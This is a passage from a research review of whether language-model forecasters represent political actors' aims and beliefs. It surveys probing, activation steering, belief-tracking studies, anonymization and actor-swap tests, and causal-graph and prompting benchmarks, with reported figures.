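- *Specificity*: the change affects what the model predicts for that actor, and leaves its picture of other actors and of the facts alone.

A probe that predicts a model's output well may not offer a way to control it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used probes to predict which type of event would come next in a story. Of the four models tested, the probes worked best on Gemma, but pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction did not change its stories as intended. The same method did change stories as intended on OLMo, another open model.

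The output can also change for trivial reasons, because any large enough disturbance will alter what a model writes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends three checks. Matched statements with reversed labels test whether the probe has learned the form of a sentence, and paraphrases test whether it depends on particular words. The third check is to push the activations equally far in random directions, which should have no comparable effect.

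### What probes have read in forecasters

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B to predict whether its final answer would be correct. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions into bins and averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration term in the Brier score formula also uses bins but averages the squared gaps. They also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. They repeated these steps on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

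| Model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Correct ranked above wrong, stated confidence | Correct ranked above wrong, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The Eternis model was overconfident. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did, so a formula that lowered the high confidences might have brought much of the same improvement. On the GLM models, the probes did separate correct and wrong answers better than stated confidence, though only GLM-4.5-Air's advantage remained clear after the researchers removed runs whose reasoning had revealed the answer or the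 probability.

When the researchers removed or added an article, the output of a probe of this kind also moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 83.6% of 1,792 cases. In the 107 cases where a removal shifted the confidence but left the written reasoning unchanged, the directions still agreed 78.5% of the time. Much of the signal was present before the model began to reason. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 76% of the time, matching the probe that read them late in the reasoning.

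None of this is evidence about actors, because the probe was trained on labels that recorded only whether each answer was right. It may detect only how far one candidate answer leads the others in probability. When Sarfati and colleagues forced the larger 32B model to answer immediately, it was right 54% of the time on the third of questions where one candidate dominated, and 9% of the time on the third where the probability was most spread out. A candidate can dominate because the model has inferred what an official wants, or because every article names it. The researchers also did not change the activations, so they did not test whether the activations control the model's answers.

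### Answers that are readable before the text reveals them

Like the forced answers, the early signal in the Eternis model suggests that written reasoning may add little. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice tests. At many points in each piece of reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer. They used a probe to read the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from the text so far whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

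The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before it could be inferred from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy, with zero meaning equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was a less reliable guide than DeepSeek-R1's even on hard questions. Answers also tended to be readable earlier in larger models, since a question that a small model must work through may be simple recall for a large one.

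If forecasts behave the same way, a model would already have its answer before writing out its reasoning when a familiar base rate can settle the question. It might need the written steps to predict how one government will respond to another's response. This is a conjecture, because exam questions, unlike forecasts, have known answers, and nobody has repeated the experiment on forecasts sorted by difficulty.

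Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045). Someone auditing written reasoning can therefore treat a change of course as somewhat better evidence of real uncertainty than reasoning that goes straight to its conclusion. But the study found no consistent link between when the text changed course and when the probe's reading shifted.

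### Voters, or associations between groups and parties

A probe for a political forecaster should detect political information. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of political parties inside seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and used them to estimate how groups voted in six national elections.

The method relies on how a layer computes its output. One part of each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a token's activations:

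change = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + *m*₃*v*₃ + …

The vectors *v* are the same for every prompt, and only the weights *m* depend on the text. If some of the vectors favour a particular party, their weights show how strongly a given description calls up that party. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a probe for each party on its policy positions, which they took from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat.
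2. They selected the fixed vectors that pointed unusually strongly along or against the probe's direction, and kept those whose reversal made the model less likely to name the party.
3. They gave the model descriptions of invented voters, with an age, education, income, job and opinions, in ten different wordings, and recorded the weights on the selected vectors.
4. They averaged the weights over many voters, in proportions that matched national surveys, and compared the resulting pattern of support with the surveys and with the model's own stated probabilities.

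The activations often, but not always, came closer to the surveys than the model's output did. The gains were largest and most consistent for demographic attributes such as age, education and employment, especially in the United States and Britain. Results for opinions varied more. In Germany, for instance, the activations seldom improved on the output for views on immigration. The method helped most where the model's output was spread almost evenly over the categories, and it helped more in models trained to follow instructions. However, the regression that links the gains to spread-out output used only cases where the activations were closer to the surveys, so it can suggest how large a gain to expect but not how often the method would make the estimate worse.

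The study estimates how support divides among groups, not who will win. Four of the six elections took place between 2019 and 2021, before any of these models came out, so the training text probably included discussion of the results.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the selected vectors control the models' output. They asked the models non-political questions about invented people, such as which ice cream flavour someone would order. Strengthening the selected vectors made the party's name more likely, while random vectors of the same size had no significant effect. The vectors therefore influence how likely the model is to name a party, but this does not show that the model represents what a voter wants and derives a vote from it.

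The researchers describe the activations as "learned statistical associations" between attributes and political outcomes, which is close to a base rate for each group. The study doesn't include a harder case that would distinguish such associations from a model of voters. For example, the party most pensioners support might announce a cut to pensions. A forecaster with a model of voters would predict that pensioners move away from the party, while one relying on an association between age and party would predict no change.

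### How models track what characters believe

Researchers have come closer to finding actors inside the model when it reads very short stories. The usual test is a false-belief task, in which a character misses an event and so believes something untrue. To answer correctly, a model has to keep the character's belief separate from the facts.

In one of the stories used in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. Probes on some middle layers of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, could decode both what the pitcher contained and what Noor believed it contained.

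The researchers then pushed the activations in a direction that separated her belief from the facts. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while random directions left it at 33%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 85% in stories where the character's belief was true. Pushing in the direction of the character's belief alone did not help, although probes could detect that belief too.

The effect was weaker for predicting actions, which is what forecasting requires. Altering the model with the direction found on belief questions raised its accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do next from 30% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 81% on the same task without any intervention. The direction also isn't specific to Noor, because it came from comparing main characters in general with an all-knowing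 observer. In a story with two mistaken characters, it might change the model's answers about both.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how Llama-3-70B tracks characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

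1. In layers 20–34, the model marks each character and object by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. In layers 33–38, copies of these marks appear at the word for each drink, which ties the drink to the person and the container.
3. The question contains the marks for Carla and the cup. At the last token, the model uses them to find the matching drink, but retrieves only its position, "the second drink" (layers 34–52).
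4. In layers 52–56, it uses that position to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. To test the account, they used another story with different drinks, where the correct answer was the first drink, tea. They copied activations from that story into the original run at the last token. When the activations came from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they came from a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories. The activations from these earlier layers must therefore have contained a drink's position rather than the drink itself. If the text states that Bob can see Carla, a further lookback lets the model add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs.

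*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that an intervention meant to change a belief may not be specific to that belief. A capable model told that Anna believes a cup is blue, and that the cup is really red, can report either colour on request. One part of the activations holds the value, and another, active when the question comes, selects whether the answer should reflect Anna's belief or reality. When the researchers trained an intervention to change the believed colour, it changed answers about reality almost as well (89–95% of the effect carried over). Someone who made the same intervention in a forecaster might think they had changed only what a general believes about enemy troops, when they had also changed where the model places the troops.

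Steele and colleagues also warn that an intervention optimised to flip an answer may succeed without using the model's normal mechanism. They ran several checks to guard against this. In one, they removed the selecting part during ordinary use and found that the model depends on it. They found the same structure in three model families.

### From short stories to a crisis

These circuits track who knows what, which a forecaster would need to judge, for example, whether a commander has heard of a ceasefire. But the stories have one or two characters and one relevant fact, and the text usually states who saw what. Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 stories for which the model already gave correct answers. In a real crisis, several governments hide their aims, misjudge one another and answer to parliaments or armies. The forecaster must infer those aims from conflicting reports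 and work out what each government can do to achieve them.

Work on games comes closer to this, since a player has to anticipate someone with different interests. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for an opponent's hidden strategy. The probes usually identified it more accurately than the models did when asked. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different strategy, the model's play moved closer to how it plays against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The representation therefore has some influence on the decision, but much less than one would want from an actor model. Choosing the best reply to the strategy the probe identified would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

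The probes were also less accurate when the model had to infer more. In the larger models, they could tell two types of opponent apart more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated how each type plays. When the prompt stated only what each type stood to gain, and the model had to work out how each would play, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. A forecaster who predicts a government's actions from its interests has to make the same kind of inference.

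*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) found a similar gap. It tested four open models on 144 simple two-player games with all payoffs shown. Probes could recover which action the payoffs favoured for the model itself, but not which action they favoured for the opponent. The models were choosing their own move rather than predicting someone else's, so a forecaster might represent more about the other player. Still, the result is a reason not to treat good play as evidence that a model represents its opponent well.

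The same study shows that behaviour reveals little about mechanism. Two versions of Qwen2.5, one trained to follow instructions and one not, made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, but the strength of the internal incentive signal predicted choices beyond what the payoffs predicted only in the trained version. Strengthening the signal nevertheless shifted the preferences of both versions, most clearly in games where one action was better whatever the opponent did. Before these interventions, the researchers removed the part of the signal that favoured one answer letter. Near the end of the network, this removal eliminated almost the whole effect, so without it they would have mistaken a push towards a letter for a change in incentives.

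A direction may also represent a trait of the wrong actor. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that a model represents its own altruism partly separately from its expectation that others are altruistic, so changing one is not the same as changing the other.

All three findings have appeared together only in an artificial setting. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on sequences from two simple automata, each responding to the other's output according to its own hidden state. The networks learned to represent the two hidden states in separate parts of their activations. Replacing the representation of one automaton moved the prediction about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict after the same change.

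One reason to expect such separation is that it lets a network track many independent actors using far fewer numbers. Ten independent actors with three possible states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so representing a general belief about all of them takes 59,048 numbers. Representing a separate belief about each actor takes only 10 × 2 = 20.

But Ehrlich and colleagues also found that the separation can break down when the network sees only a coarse version of the sequence. News is a very coarse record of what governments do, so the result may not carry over to a forecaster. Ehrlich and colleagues leave large pretrained models to future work.

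### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have altered a forecaster's internal representation of an actor and measured the effect on the forecast. The methods exist, and the experiment could use invented disputes. Suppose a president has sent troops to a border, and the question is whether she will withdraw them within a month. In one version of the invented articles, she needs a settlement before an election, while in the other she gains from prolonging the dispute. Both versions have the same length and tone and mention withdrawal equally often.

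1. Write several hundred such pairs. In half of them, ask whether the troops will leave, and in the other half whether they will stay, so that the same aim sometimes raises the probability and sometimes lowers it.
2. Train a probe to read the president's aim, and test it on disputes with new names and wording.
3. Take a new pair and run the version in which she wants a settlement. Replace the part of the activations that represents her aim with the corresponding part from the other version, and record the new forecast.
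4. Repeat the replacement with random directions of the same size and with the representation of the rival president's aim. Also repeat it after removing whatever merely pushes the stated probability up or down.
5. Add a rule that gives parliament the final decision, make clear that parliament has already made up its mind, and replace the president's aim again.

The size of the effect is the share of the gap between the two versions that the replacement closes:

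share = (*p*ₙ − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the forecasts for the two unaltered versions and *p*ₙ is the forecast after the replacement. If the forecasts for withdrawal are 70% and 30%, and the replacement lowers the first to 40%, the share is (40 − 70)/(30 − 70) = 75%. As in the removal test, each forecast should be an average over many runs.

A forecaster that applies a base rate for border disputes would show no gap. One that merely associates the president's aim with withdrawal would show a gap, but the replacement would still change its forecast when the rule gives the decision to parliament. If the forecaster models the president as an actor, the replacement should close much of the gap when she decides and have almost no effect when parliament does. It should also leave unrelated forecasts unchanged, such as one for next month's rainfall at the border.

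A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might represent her aim in a form that a simple probe cannot detect, or spread it over several layers so that a replacement at one layer has little effect.

The experiment also requires access to the activations, which the interfaces to closed models do not provide. Outsiders can therefore run it only on open models, and buyers of a forecaster built on a closed model have to rely on tests that change the prompt.

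## Hiding the actors' names

One test that needs only the prompt hides who the case is about. The evaluator replaces every name in the evidence, shifts all the dates by the same amount and keeps the order of events. Other language models then try to identify the case, and if they succeed, the evaluator has to hide more. The forecaster then answers the same questions about the original and disguised versions. It should do much worse on the disguised version if its accuracy came from remembering the outcome, and about equally well on both if it reasons from the roles, aims and past conduct that the text describes.

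### Five disguised events

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on a sale or ban of TikTok, the threatened removal of Super Micro from the Nasdaq, and President Trump's tariffs. For each event, they built a dated timeline from news reports and posts on five social media platforms. They then chose 25 cutoff dates per event, 125 in all, showed six models only the timeline before each cutoff, and asked what would happen next.

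The disguise takes three steps:

1. A program replaces each name consistently and shifts all dates by one random offset of up to 180 days in either direction, so the gaps between events stay the same.
2. Three other language models read the result and try to name the event and the period. The researchers release an event only if none of the three can name it, though a model may still recognise what type of event it is.
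3. A final pass compares the disguised text with the original and repairs passages that the replacements have garbled.

The models estimate the probability that events will happen within stated periods, and they also predict dates. The probability score is 100 times a weighted average of 1 − |*p* − *y*|, the score used in the study of the Iran war. The average gives more weight to questions that resolve soon after the cutoff and less weight to questions about very short periods. The date score measures how far a predicted date is from the true one, relative to the 30-day period in which the event fell. Always answering 50%, or always guessing the middle of the period, scores about 50.

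| Forecaster | Probability score | Date score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Frequency of similar events so far | 53.8 | none | none |
| The same over the last seven days | 54.2 | none | none |

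The probability score again rewards overconfidence, but the researchers report the same ranking of models under the Brier score.

Every model beat both simple heuristics by at least eight points, so the models do more than count events in the timeline. They may still rely on wider base rates from their training that the heuristics lack, such as how often governments postpone announced tariffs. The models did worst on questions about the same event over different periods, from 7 to 90 days. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to predict that whatever currently dominates the news will continue in the near term, a mistake typical of forecasters that follow surface cues.

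### Two readings of a one-point gap

When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the probability score rose by only 1.0 point on average. This is evidence that the models were not recalling memorized outcomes. If they had been, the real names should have pushed the scores far above the seventies. On the disguised timelines, the models gave events that happened an average probability of only about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave them about 46%.

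The argument has two weak points. First, a model may have memorised that the tariffs took effect but not whether a particular announcement came within a particular week, so memory may help little on such detailed questions. Second, a model that recognised an event despite the disguise would gain nothing from seeing the names. The audit makes such recognition less likely, but a strong forecaster might recognise an event that three auditors missed.

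The small gap also suggests that the models make little use of what they know about particular leaders and institutions. A forecaster who understands Trump well should predict better when told that the president in the text is Trump. However, the name may add nothing if the text already shows how he behaves. The tariff timeline has 168 entries, and a reader can learn from them that the president repeatedly threatens, delays and bargains. In that case, names should help more at the early cutoff dates, when the timeline is still short, but the researchers do not break the 1.0-point gap down by date, model or event.

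The average may also hide larger effects. If names raised the score by nine points on one event and lowered it by one point on each of the other four, the average gain would still be 1.0. Names can also do harm. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) introduced the term "distraction effect" for how a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of a news item.

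Country names can have a similar effect. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths in armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Llama predicted a rise that large in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per violent event, but it happened in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, and missed the five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them.

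The test does not support so strong a conclusion, since a forecaster with only the country and the month can do little more than give the country's usual answer. A simple statistical model without country names did better, but it had recent figures on deaths, which the language models lacked. Still, Llama's usual answer was wrong three times out of four, so the name seems to have served as a label for "war zone" rather than a source of knowledge about who was fighting and why.

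### What disappears with the names

Hiding details can also remove information that a forecaster legitimately needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss with 2,488 transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each transcript and estimated the risk that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could hardly have remembered the downgrades.

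When the model read the original text, an increase of one standard deviation in its risk estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. The difference was 4.7 points when a program had replaced names and numbers with labels such as "FIRM_1", and 4.9 points when a language model had masked the text and rewritten it where necessary. The researchers then repeated the program's masking, each time leaving one category of detail in place.

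| Details left in the text | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All (original text) | 6.1 points |
| Only numbers, including dates | 5.8 points |
| Only agents (people, organisations and groups) | 5.8 points |
| Only other names, such as products and laws | 5.1 points |
| Only places | 4.9 points |
| None | 4.7 points |

Numbers and agents therefore recovered more of the lost predictive power than places did. This ranking is only suggestive, because the first estimate alone has a standard error of about 1.1 points and because numbers and agents are far more common in these transcripts than places. A company's name also gives the model information about the company's debts, industry and past ratings, so the value of agents' names doesn't show that the model reasons about managers' aims.

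The loss of predictive power does not seem to come only from failing to recognise the company. GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 66.9% of transcripts after the simple masking, compared with 9.0% after the more thorough method, but the two methods reduced predictive power by about the same amount. One possible reason is that the simple method removed more of the text, and with it more information unrelated to identity.

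Wu and colleagues had the model score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's own method, such as liquidity and competitive position, and support each score with an exact quotation, to find out how the loss arises. Masking can change a score by leading the model to cite different evidence or to judge the same passage differently. As an example of the second, the researchers describe a layoff of 10,000 people, which looks like deepening trouble at a struggling retailer and disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company, although the two announcements read the same once the name and number are hidden.

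The researchers separated the two effects by building four average scores for each transcript and measuring how much of the variation in downgrades each one explained (the adjusted *R*²):

- *R*²₁ uses the original evidence and the original judgments.
- *R*²₂ uses the evidence cited after masking, but keeps the original judgment of any passage cited in both versions.
- *R*²₃ uses the original evidence, but takes the masked version's judgment of the shared passages.
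- *R*²₄ uses the evidence and the judgments from the masked version.

The effect of changing the evidence depends on whether one changes it before or after the judgments, so they averaged the two orders:

loss from different evidence = ½[(*R*²₁ − *R*²₂) + (*R*²₃ − *R*²₄)].

About 41% of the total loss came from the model using different evidence, and the remaining 59% from it judging the same evidence differently. This split assumes that the quotations show what the model relied on, which is as uncertain here as it is for other written reasoning.

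The results of the credit study and SocietyBench are compatible. Wang and colleagues hid names and dates, while Wu and colleagues also hid financial figures, and a reader can learn far more about the actors from a long timeline than from a single call with investors. Still, the credit study means that a drop in accuracy after anonymization is not proof of memorization.

### When placeholders confuse the model

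Anonymizing a question can itself cause errors. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) replaced names in eleven standard benchmarks and tested five older models. In one question about solar eclipses, numbered place labels replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and a model that had answered the original correctly chose the wrong option. In another, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40. With both prices hidden, the model concluded that the euro had fallen, although the remaining text didn't show which way it had moved.

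The effect of hiding names depended on the task and the type of replacement. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a benchmark that requires finding facts in supplied documents, but only from 0.73 to 0.70 on long reasoning problems. On the same reasoning problems, general labels such as "city" lowered the score to 0.58 and blanking out the names lowered it to 0.52, presumably because the model could no longer tell the characters apart. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no noticeable difference.

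This is a reason for a forecasting test to give each actor a distinct replacement name, use it consistently, and leave amounts of money and vote counts unchanged unless they reveal the case. The test also needs a control, for which the evaluator can disguise events that happened after the model's training ended, so the model has no outcome to remember. Any drop in accuracy when those events are disguised comes from lost information or confusion, and the evaluator can compare it with the drop on older events.

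### Swapping in an actor with a different record

A sharper test replaces an actor with another whose record is different. Suppose that government A has carried out most of its past threats, and government B has dropped most of its own. Both issue the same ultimatum. An invented forecaster gives these probabilities that the government will follow through:

| Name in the text | No record in the text | A's record in the text | B's record in the text |
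|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 70% | 72% | 34% |
| Government B | 30% | 68% | 30% |

Changing the name moves the forecast by 40 points when the text contains no record, but by only four when it contains one. This forecaster knows a lot about both governments, but restoring their names in a detailed timeline would hardly change its forecasts. SocietyBench's check therefore could not distinguish it from a forecaster that knows nothing about them, but the forecasts in the column without a record would.

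*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) offers a model for the controls. It kept the facts of human rights cases fixed and changed which article of the European Convention the question asked about. The verdict changed in 31–59% of cases, depending on the model, while merely rewording the question changed it in 14–23%. Because two articles can rightly lead to the same verdict, the researchers also built a set of cases in which the correct answer had to change. An actor-swap test likewise needs a reworded version, to measure how often wording alone changes the forecast, and cases in which the two actors' records clearly point to different outcomes. The actors should also have similar means, since swapping a large country for a small one changes what the actor can do as well as what it tends to do.

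No published study seems to have run this test on a forecaster. Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026) came closest in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*. They gave small open models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, up to 100 past events involving certain countries and asked which of 42 types of event would come next. They then swapped the countries' names throughout, so that one country appeared with another's history. Accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.4 points. When they also shuffled the names of the event types, it changed by between −6.8 and +9.2 points.

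These models apparently relied on the history in the prompt and hardly at all on what they knew about the countries. But each actor kept its own history under its new name, so the experiment resembles hiding the names more than giving an actor a different record. The only reported result is overall accuracy, which can stay the same while individual forecasts change. The models may also have done little more than count past events. When the history included only events that involved the same actors, choosing the most frequent past event type was right in 40–43% of cases, more often than any of the models.

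Other researchers have swapped countries to study bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) uses 79 scenarios with blanks for two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asks which side acted more justifiably. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares a model's legal analyses of identical scenarios in which the countries trade roles. An unbiased model should treat the countries alike in both tests, but a forecaster should not always do so, because the same border incident may lead one government to go to war and another to apologize. The scenarios could still be used for an actor-swap test by asking what each government will do next.

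Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had Llama-3.1-70B predict members' votes from their personal details and speeches about each proposal. In one experiment, they kept the members the same but reversed the speeches, so that arguments for a proposal became arguments against it. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the most common vote scores 0.666. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from the members' identities, and the strongest single predictor was national party. As in Ball and colleagues' study of voters, the model could merely be associating party with vote.

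An actor-swap test is ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster that has only learned how often each government carries out its threats would also answer 70% for A and 30% for B. The evaluator can then change A's incentives, for example by adding a coalition partner that will leave if A goes ahead. That leaves A's base rate at 70% but should lower a forecast based on an actor model.

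## Making the forecaster build an explicit causal or actor model

If a forecaster has no model of the people involved, requiring it to write one down should improve its forecasts. An evaluator can test this by running the same language model on the same questions and evidence, with and without a modelling step, and comparing scores. A good test also includes a control in which the forecaster does an equal amount of other writing, since any extra step gives it another chance to notice a deadline or a condition it misread.

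Hardly any published study meets all these requirements. Most also ask for a causal model of events, which need not include anyone's aims.

### Causal graphs in WorldReasoner

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, built a benchmark of 345 resolved questions from news stories and Polymarket. It works as follows:

1. Each question has a simulated date, normally halfway between its opening and its resolution. The forecaster can search a stored collection of articles, and software hides everything published after that date.
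2. The forecaster gives an answer with a probability and, in some conditions, a graph of dated events joined by causal links.
3. Separate agents, which know the outcome, read the later articles and build a "hindsight graph" of the events that led to it.
4. The researchers score the answer against the outcome and the forecaster's graph against the hindsight graph.

They ran six models (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4) on 120 of the questions. They then dropped every model-question pair in which the question had opened before the model's training cutoff, which left 525 pairs.

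| Condition | Accuracy | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, question only | 58.7% | none |
| Causal graph from the model's own knowledge | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | none |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| Live web | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and a yes-or-no forecast counts as correct if it assigns the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The live-web result is only an upper bound, because the web may already have contained the outcomes.

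Search alone raised the models' accuracy by about ten points. Adding a graph to search lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, or 23 correct answers out of 525. Accuracy and Brier scores worsened for all six models, though GPT-5.4's Brier score hardly moved (0.181 to 0.182) while it lost five correct answers out of 55. Without search, the graph helped three models and hurt three. Since the models answered overlapping questions, the six declines are not independent. The study is good evidence that the graphs brought no large gain, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

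The agents also saw different evidence in each condition because they ran their own searches. Chi and colleagues measured *source precision*, the share of an agent's sources that also appear in the material behind the hindsight graph. It fell from 62.9% to 58.5% when agents had to build a graph, with a drop for every model. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from using worse sources rather than from reasoning worse.

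*Key-event recall* is the share of the five most important events in the hindsight graph that also appear in the forecaster's graph. A recall of 9.8% means the forecaster found about half an event out of five on average. The measure is strict, since the descriptions must share enough words and the dates must be within seven days. A matching method that allows for paraphrase gave 14.2%. Some key events happen after the simulated date, so the forecaster has to predict both the events and their timing. A forecaster could understand a government's aims and still get no credit for predicting the decisive vote because it expected the vote a month too early.

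### Why hindsight graphs are imperfect references

Human reviewers checked 492 events from the hindsight graphs and accepted 336 of them (68.3%). They rejected 113 for factual errors: 60 did not match the cited source, 27 had the wrong date, and the reviewers could not confirm that 26 had happened as described. They left the other 43 undecided. They did not check every causal link or the scores that determine which events count as most important.

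The procedure favours complicated histories. Each graph must have more than ten events and a causal chain of at least three steps, and the software adds intermediate causes until the graph qualifies. An outcome with one simple cause, such as a minister's sudden death, would still get a long chain. The graph also includes only what happened, whereas a good forecaster should consider several possible paths in advance.

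Chi and colleagues compared the graphs with Polymarket prices as an outside check. The graph's overall direction matched the price movement on 75.3% of 81 questions. This is weak support, because the graph builder knew the outcome and prices also tend to move toward it.

Correct forecasts had somewhat better graphs than incorrect ones (10.8% recall against 8.0%) and much better sources (62.6% precision against 48.0%), but this may be because questions with plenty of relevant coverage are easier. Chi and colleagues suspect that the models' main difficulty is turning a graph into a probability. One day before resolution, GPT-4o recovered nearly as many key events as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% against 13.3%), but its accuracy was lower (66.9% against 79.6%).

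The hindsight graphs also don't describe actors in any detail. They can label an event as a decision, but their format cannot record what the decision-maker wanted, believed or could do, so a forecaster would get no direct credit for modeling actors well.

### Prompts that prescribe a way of reasoning

A simpler intervention is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such additions with a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

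The table shows how four of the prompts changed the Brier score; negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis accounts for repeated questions and models, while the simpler one treats all forecasts as independent. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

| Added instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
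| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Imagine scenarios in which the event does and does not occur | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

Prompting for base rates helped slightly if at all, prompting for scenarios had no clear effect, and prompting for Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability by the strength of each piece of evidence) made forecasts less accurate. Forecasts were on average 19.9 points from 50% with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13.4 with the plain prompt, although the models had no new information. These more extreme forecasts cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, because asking for step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% (to an average distance of 17.2 points) without making them less accurate.

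In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and combined several instructions, but no combination reliably helped. With one prompt, written by superforecasters, the models had to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds, which is close to building a small causal model. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The average forecast with it was 50%, while the models' averages over all prompts lay between 41.5% and 44.8%. Thinking of conditions under which an event might happen may have made the event seem more likely.

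The titles of the 37 prompts suggest that none of them asked the model to consider who would decide the outcome and what they wanted. Doing so would not have helped with many of the questions anyway, such as whether the temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher a week later.

### Event counts against headlines

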